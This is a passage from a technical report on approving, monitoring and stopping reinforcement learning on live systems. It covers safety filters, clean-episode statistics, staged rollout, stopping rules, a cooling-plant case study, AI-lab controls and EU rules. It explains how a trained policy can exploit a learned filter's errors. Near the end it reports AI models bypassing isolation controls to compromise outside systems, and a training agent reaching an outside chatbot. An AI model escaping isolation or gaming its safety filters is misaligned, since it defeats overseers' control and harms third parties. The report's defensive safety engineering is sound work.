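For an 8-by-8 grid with four actions, 30 successive policies and a 5% chance of failure, their formula gives an uncertainty of about 10.3 / √n after n visits. To reduce that to 0.01, the agent would have to try every action in every cell more than a million times. Each training run in their grid experiments collected only 15,000 samples.

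The practical algorithm, CAP, instead adjusts κ during training, much as a Lagrangian method adjusts its weight. The theorem doesn't cover this version, and κ can rise only after the agent has gone over budget.

CAP had no budget violations in 100 simulated grids. For a half-cheetah with a speed limit, an average of 1.7 of CAP's 100 training episodes broke the limit. A Lagrangian method took 1,000 episodes to reach about the same reward and had 108 violations. It had none in its first 100 episodes because it had not yet learned to run fast enough to break the limit. Much of CAP's advantage therefore comes from learning in fewer episodes, which gives it fewer chances to break the limit.

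In a racing game where the agent learned from images and the car was not allowed to skid, CAP violated the constraint in 93.3 of about 200 episodes. The Lagrangian method violated it in 101.3 and barely learned to drive. An agent that starts with no knowledge of skidding apparently has to skid many times to learn about it, even with a cautious model.

ActSafe (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) stays closer to the theory. Like the algorithm with a strictly safe baseline, it combines optimism in exploration with pessimism about safety, but it uses a learned model that can handle continuous states. The proof assumes that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable and that the dynamics are fairly regular, which might not hold if, for example, a wheel suddenly drops off a kerb.

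### Checking for a way back

Pflueger and Everett propose a filter, SAVMPC, for teams that have a good simulator but can't list the dangerous states, for example when a robot drives fast over rough ground and might flip in many different ways. The filter assumes that an unsafe state is one the system can never leave, such as lying upside down, so if the simulator can find a way back from the next state to the present one, the next state must be safe.

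Before each action, the filter does the following:

1. It simulates the proposed action.
2. It tries many sequences of further actions, looking for one that returns to nearly the present state within a fixed number of steps.
3. If it finds one, it lets the agent act. Otherwise it asks the policy for a different action, and after a set number of failures it ends the episode.

The table shows how often the agent broke the constraint during training in two simulated tasks, averaged over ten runs. In the cartpole task, a cart balances a pole and earns more reward by letting it lean close to the limit. In the navigation task, the agent has to get past a sinkhole.

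| Method | Cartpole: unsafe episodes | Cartpole: reward | Navigation: unsafe episodes | Navigation: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a filter | 77.3% | 542 | 4.6% | 959 |
| PPO with SAVMPC | 0.0% | 534 | 0.0% | 843 |
| PPO with a shield that knows the unsafe states | 0.0% | 538 | 0.0% | 782 |

Pflueger and Everett also ran the filter on 300,000 random trajectories among obstacles and checked its decisions against whether each state was actually safe. It never approved an unsafe state. With a strict requirement for how close the return had to be, it rejected safe states about 264,000 times. A looser requirement reduced this to about 28,000.

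The filter used an exact model of the system's dynamics in these experiments, so they don't show what happens when the simulator is wrong. On the wet floor, a simulator that modeled the brakes as dry would find routes back that the real cart couldn't follow. Ray and colleagues' objections to defining safety as the ability to return also apply here. The filter would allow a robot arm to strike something, because the arm could still return afterward, and it would reject every forward move of a cart with no reverse gear, because the cart couldn't return.

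### Human blocking

Some dangers are easy for a person to recognize but hard to describe in code. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch an agent learn Atari games for about four hours and block actions that would cause a catastrophe. They then trained a classifier to imitate the person's decisions, which took over the blocking.

The classifier prevented all of the simple catastrophes without slowing the agent's learning. It prevented only some of the more complex ones, because the agent found situations that the classifier misjudged.

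A policy could learn to exploit the errors of any learned filter, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward. If a dangerous action earns high reward and the filter fails to block it in some situation, training can push the policy towards that situation. The filter's error rate may be much higher against a policy that has trained with it than on ordinary data. Teams should test the filter against the trained policy in a simulator before relying on it.

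Keeping a person in charge for the whole run avoids the classifier's errors, but reviewing 10 million steps at one per second would take about 2,800 hours, well over a year of full-time work. People also lose concentration, and they can't react within the few milliseconds between a robot's actions. Human blocking is more practical for an agent that makes a few slow, consequential decisions, such as approving payments.

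### Removing the filter

A policy that was safe with a filter during training may be unsafe without it. SAILR addresses this by treating each intervention as the end of the episode, with a penalty of 1, so the policy learns to avoid actions that trigger the filter. Wagener and colleagues prove that the trained policy is nearly as safe without the filter as the backup policy, provided training comes close to the best solution.

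The proof also requires the filter to allow at least one action in every state. In the half-cheetah experiment, a simple filter that predicted the height of one part of the body prevented every violation during training, but the policies trained with it were consistently unsafe without it. Wagener and colleagues think the filter probably left the agent with no acceptable alternative in some states. Policies trained with filters that planned several steps ahead were safe without a filter.

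Recovery RL has the opposite effect on what the policy learns. When the recovery policy takes over, the algorithm records the outcome as if the task policy's proposed action had caused it. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task. With it, however, the task policy may learn that driving at an obstacle is harmless, because the recovery policy always steers it away. We would expect such a task policy to need the recovery policy permanently.

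In recent robotics papers, the filter is usually meant to stay in place after training. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the policy trains with the same filter it will use in deployment and learns strategies that avoid unnecessary interventions. If the filter can't find an action it certifies as safe, it switches to a learned fallback policy, which is not guaranteed to succeed. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) adapts a trained humanoid policy to an existing filter by giving the policy information about the current constraints.

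For catastrophic harms, we would keep the filter on after release, but also test the policy without it in a simulator. If the policy causes many catastrophes there, the filter is the only protection, so a sensor fault that disables it would be much more dangerous.

### The price in reward and exploration

A filter can also stop the agent from finding the best policy. Wagener and colleagues bound the loss of reward by

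2P / (1 − γ) + ε

where P is the discounted probability that the best policy would trigger the filter and ε is the error left over from training. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, the highest possible total is 100. If P is 1%, the filter costs at most 2 of that. If P is 50%, the bound is 100 and promises nothing.

The measured losses are often small. *FAITH* reports a 3% loss in its walking task. SAVMPC lost about 2% in the cartpole task and 12% in the navigation task, where the best route presumably passed closer to the sinkhole than the filter allowed. Some of the loss can come from how a filter chooses replacement actions. The standard rule picks the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed, even if a slightly different safe action would lead to much more reward later.

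If a filter is too restrictive, the team can often recover reward by learning more about the system. For the cart, they could test the brakes on a wet floor with no wall in the way. If the deceleration turns out never to fall below 1.8 metres per second squared, the filter can safely allow higher speeds than it did when it assumed 1.6. Loosening the threshold until the agent performs better is riskier on a live system, though quicker, because a catastrophe could be the first sign that the team has gone too far.

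## Approving, monitoring and stopping a training run on a live system

Most of the policies in a live training run don't exist yet when the run is approved, so a good demonstration by the starting policy isn't enough. The approver has to assess the procedure that will produce the later policies and any safeguards between those policies and the machine.

Other industries use a safety case for this kind of decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In a safety case for live training, we would ask for the following evidence.

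| Evidence | What it should contain | Reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Worst event | What the agent could cause, who would suffer, and the highest acceptable chance of it over the whole run | The team offers only a budget on average cost |
| Starting policy | Costs from new episodes, with exploration switched on, below the budget by a margin | The tests left out exploratory actions |
| Cost record | Every episode's cost from several complete training runs in simulation | The record covers only finished policies |
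| Fallback controller | A controller that uses none of the learner's code or estimates, and a timed drill of the handover | One fault could disable both the learner and the fallback |
| Assumptions | Each condition that the guarantee depends on, with a check | An assumption has no check |

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend counting violations of each constraint separately, so that one collision isn't overlooked among dozens of overheated motors. It also helps to divide the record by phase, as Eckel and colleagues do when they report each third of training separately, so that a low count late in training doesn't obscure serious problems early on.

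The list of assumptions should be specific enough for a technician to check. For the cart in the previous section, it might include these:

- The brakes achieve at least 1.6 metres per second squared. A technician tests them on a wet floor before each shift.
- The range sensor is accurate to 10 centimetres. A second sensor of a different type checks it continuously.
- The filter finishes its calculation before the next action is due. If it is late, a separate timer applies the brakes.
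- Nobody changes the cart during the run. Any repair pauses learning until the team has repeated the tests.

### How many clean episodes are enough

Teams often offer a long record without accidents as evidence. The 95% upper limit of roughly 3/n, mentioned earlier, is the rate p at which n independent clean episodes would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 episodes without a catastrophe, or 35 days of continuous running at 100 seconds per episode. If one catastrophe occurs, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, and the test needs about 47,000 episodes in total.

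A system that only just meets the target will almost certainly fail this test. To have a 90% chance of getting through 30,000 episodes without a catastrophe, a system needs a true catastrophe rate of about 1 in 285,000 episodes, which is 28 times lower than the target.

Running the test on the live system would also risk causing the catastrophes it is meant to help prevent. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 episodes, the 30,000 episodes have a 95% chance of containing at least one catastrophe. The team therefore has to collect most of this evidence in a simulator, or from components it can test without putting anyone at risk.

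The episodes must also resemble the conditions of the real run, because thirty thousand episodes on a dry floor are no evidence of how the system will behave on a wet one.

### Why each update weakens the evidence

Suppose a team has its 30,000 clean episodes for policy πₖ, and the algorithm then produces πₖ₊₁. If the new policy departs from the old one's choice of action with probability at most η in any state, then over an episode of H steps

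risk of πₖ₊₁ ≤ risk of πₖ + Hη

For 1,000-step episodes, η must be at most 1 in 10 million to keep the added risk below 1 in 10,000. The usual trust region in Constrained Policy Optimization allows departures of up to about 7% in an average state, which puts the bound on added risk far above 100%. The true risk will usually change by much less than the bound, but we can't confirm this from the old episodes.

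Small updates are still useful for ordinary costs, because they let a team estimate a new policy's cost from old data. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that this becomes harder as the two policies diverge. If the new policy is 1% more likely than the old one to take each of the 1,000 actions in a recorded episode, that episode gets a weight of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, in the estimate and can outweigh all the others combined. If the new policy is only 0.1% more likely to take each action, the weight is about 2.7.

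As in Dejavu, the approved policy can stay frozen while the learner trains a candidate, which gives the team time to test it. Testing ten releases for 30,000 episodes each would take 300,000 episodes, compared with 15 million for testing all 500 iterates. But if all ten releases have a violation rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, there is a 40% chance that at least one bad policy will pass when each is tested at 95% confidence. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 53,000 violation-free episodes per release.

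Few teams could run that many trials. It is more practical to collect evidence about a component that stays the same when the policy changes, such as a runtime filter with a fixed model of the system. Such a filter blocks dangerous actions from any policy. The evidence then covers the brakes, sensors and filter code, and remains valid until one of them changes or wears out. A filter that learns along with the policy loses this advantage, because each update changes the filter too.

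Two independent safeguards also need far less testing than one very reliable safeguard. Suppose the filter misses one dangerous action in 1,000 and a mechanical stop fails one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail on one dangerous action in a million. About 3,000 trials of each without a failure would support the individual rates, whereas supporting the combined rate directly would take about three million trials of the whole system. But if one in ten of the filter's failures comes from a power fault that also disables the stop, both fail on about one dangerous action in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

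A team may have to rely on a fallback "watchdog" controller to prevent a catastrophe, because it can't test each new policy thoroughly enough. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues advise against explicitly relying on one. That is good advice for designing the policy, which should rarely need the controller to intervene.

### Increasing exposure in stages

A run can begin where the worst event is less severe. For the cart, the stages might be:

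1. The policy proposes actions while the existing controller drives, and the team compares the two.
2. The policy drives an empty cart at a tenth of full speed in a closed area, first frozen and then learning.
3. The cart carries loads at half speed, with trained staff nearby.
4. The cart works at full speed among other people.

A cart moving at a tenth of its full speed has a hundredth of the kinetic energy, so a collision that would be catastrophic in the fourth stage may be only a bump in the second. Something other than the policy, such as a governor on the motor, has to enforce the speed limit.

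Each stage needs its own acceptance test, because passing one stage doesn't prove that the next is safe. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, and people are less predictable than walls. The team should start each stage with a frozen policy.

Risk also depends on how many machines run the new policy. If learning goes well on one cart and the operator then sends the policy to 200 carts overnight, the fleet will run as many episodes in a day as the first cart ran in 200 days. Releasing the policy to two or three carts first adds little delay and limits the damage from a bad update.

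### Warning signs and stopping rules

The team should write its stopping rules before the run, when nobody has a reason to explain away bad results. The thresholds in this table are examples, and a real team would set its own using the simulated runs.

| Warning sign | Example of a rule | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| More near misses | Pause at 32 in 1,000 episodes if the normal number is 20 | The policy is moving closer to the hazard |
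| A change in how often the filter intervenes | Pause if the rate doubles or falls to zero | The policy is pushing against the limit, or the filter has failed |
| Measured cost above the estimates | Pause if the average gap over three batches exceeds three standard errors | The system has changed, or the learned estimates are wrong |
| Repeated recovery steps | Pause after more in a row than in any simulated run | The algorithm can't get back within the budget |

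If near misses are independent, a normal batch has about a 0.8% chance of reaching 32 by luck. Over 50 batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about a third. That is reasonable if a pause takes a few hours, but staff should expect some false alarms so that they don't start ignoring alarms.

The rule for cost estimates uses three batches because a single batch is too noisy. Suppose the algorithm predicts a cost of 22 and the team measures 26 over 50 episodes, with a standard deviation of 15. The gap is 1.9 standard errors. If the same gap persists for three batches, it is 3.3 standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance.

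Some events should stop the run automatically, without a statistical test. These include a catastrophe, a failed check on an assumption, a fault in the filter and loss of contact with the monitoring system.

The rules must also specify whether stopping means freezing learning, returning to the last approved policy, handing control to the fallback or cutting the power. Cutting the power is the safest choice for a cart on level ground but the worst for a drone in the air. Freezing learning leaves the current policy in control, so it doesn't help if that policy is the problem.

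Anyone on duty should be able to stop the run, but restarting it should require the original approver's consent. The team needs to find the cause and test the fix first, then restart from an earlier stage. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes similar steps at OpenAI after a model built for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

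### Learning to run a cooling plant

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-documented case of learning on live equipment. DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane trained a controller called BCOOLER on two chiller plants, which supply cold water for air conditioning. One plant served a university campus, and the other served a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

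BCOOLER followed Google's earlier work on cooling its own data centres, and sources disagree about whether to count that work as reinforcement learning. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes it as reinforcement learning that picks new settings every five minutes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count it without a public primary source showing that the controller used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. Luo and colleagues report that BCOOLER's core algorithm is similar to the data centre one, which supports the first view. The economics survey does count BCOOLER's trials in the two commercial buildings, but as live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

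The team had no accurate simulator of the plants, so BCOOLER had to learn from the plants themselves. Every five minutes, it chose settings as follows:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 fixed limits on its actions.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination and its effect on 24 constrained measurements, such as water temperature.
3. It discarded any combination whose predicted effect, plus a margin for disagreement among the networks, broke a limit.
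4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, adjusted for uncertainty. In 5% of cases, it tried a promising but uncertain one.

A full day has 288 such decisions, so the plant carried out about 14 exploratory actions each day under BCOOLER. BCOOLER retrained its networks daily on all the data so far, producing a new policy each time.

Several safeguards did not depend on the learner. The plant's existing rule-based controller ran the plant by default, and BCOOLER could take over only after an operator flipped a switch. The building management system had its own safety checks and could change BCOOLER's actions before passing them to the equipment. The rule-based controller automatically took over again if BCOOLER exceeded a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce an action. Either company could also switch BCOOLER off, but only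 Trane could switch it back on.

The researchers also tested each new model before using it, and found that early models ignored the proposed actions and made predictions from the plant's state alone. These models still scored well on accuracy because the logs came from the old controller, which had rarely varied its settings. Luo and colleagues turned engineers' knowledge into a few dozen tests, such as whether the model predicts lower energy use when a lightly loaded plant switches off its second chiller. They came to use the combined score as the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

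For the evaluation, BCOOLER and the old controller ran each plant on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues excluded data from the two hours after every handover and compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

The new controller met the constraints on measurements most of the time, about as often as the old one did. Some violations occurred because the team had set limits too tight for either controller to meet. Luo and colleagues had accepted that small violations would occur, and they considered it impossible to guarantee that future measurements would stay within limits. The project therefore belongs in the second row of this report's first table, which covers harms that an operator can absorb if the average stays low.

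The experiments provide much less evidence about rare accidents. BCOOLER ran on alternate days in two three-month tests, so it was in control for at most about 90 days. Even if none of those days had an accident, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the accident rate at about 3.3% per day. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 days would take about 82 accident-free years at one plant, so the safety argument has to rely on the building's own checks and the fallback.

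The approved system also changed while it ran. The team fixed software, improved the code that carried out BCOOLER's actions, and relaxed several constraints that were blocking actions the old controller took. Those changes were probably sensible, but relaxing a constraint can invalidate earlier evidence. An approver should require a new signature for each such change, even if the learning algorithm stays the same.

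### What an AI laboratory reports

Developers of language-model agents have started adopting similar controls. In July 2026, OpenAI models bypassed isolation controls during an internal security evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes the incident and its aftermath.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning runs that involve tools and models above a set capability level. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers.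 Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites expert estimates that computing for the July incident investigation cost $4 million to $15 million.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that come before a human response, starting with detectors that read the model's internal activity and ending with an automated investigation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and treats a full safety case as a long-term aim. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, the guidelines also require another employee to write a critique of the safety argument, and they give each senior reviewer a veto.

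An incident on September 20 shows why an approver should ask for a timed stop as well as a written rule. An agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a network misconfiguration. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for 2.5 hours before it stopped. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

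It has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control works regardless of what code the researchers have written, and output also stops if the control fails. A robot that acts ten times a second would take 90,000 actions in 2.5 hours and 350 in 35 seconds. Even 35 seconds would be too slow for a robot about to hit someone, so that robot needs a filter on the machine.

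These are mostly OpenAI's own accounts of its procedures, so they are better evidence of what it intends to do than of how reliably its controls work.

### EU rules on testing and self-evolving machines

The European Union's AI Act bears on live learning. Article 60 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, sets rules for testing certain high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions before they go on the market. The provider needs a testing plan and approval from a market surveillance authority. A test may last up to six months, with one possible extension of six more. People who take part must generally give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions. After a serious incident, the provider must take immediate mitigation measures or else suspend or end the test.

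The act also covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but under Article 43 a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and documented it at the first assessment. A team that plans to keep training a live system would therefore need to define the permitted changes before that first assessment.

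Under the Machinery Regulation, as adopted in 2023, the control systems of machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must not cause actions beyond the machine's defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The regulation also forbids changes to settings or rules that could lead to hazardous situations, including changes the machine generates during its learning phase. An independent body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour.

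Neither law specifies a required number of episodes without violations or an acceptable algorithm. Both take effect in stages and can be amended, so the approver should check which provisions apply on the date of the run.
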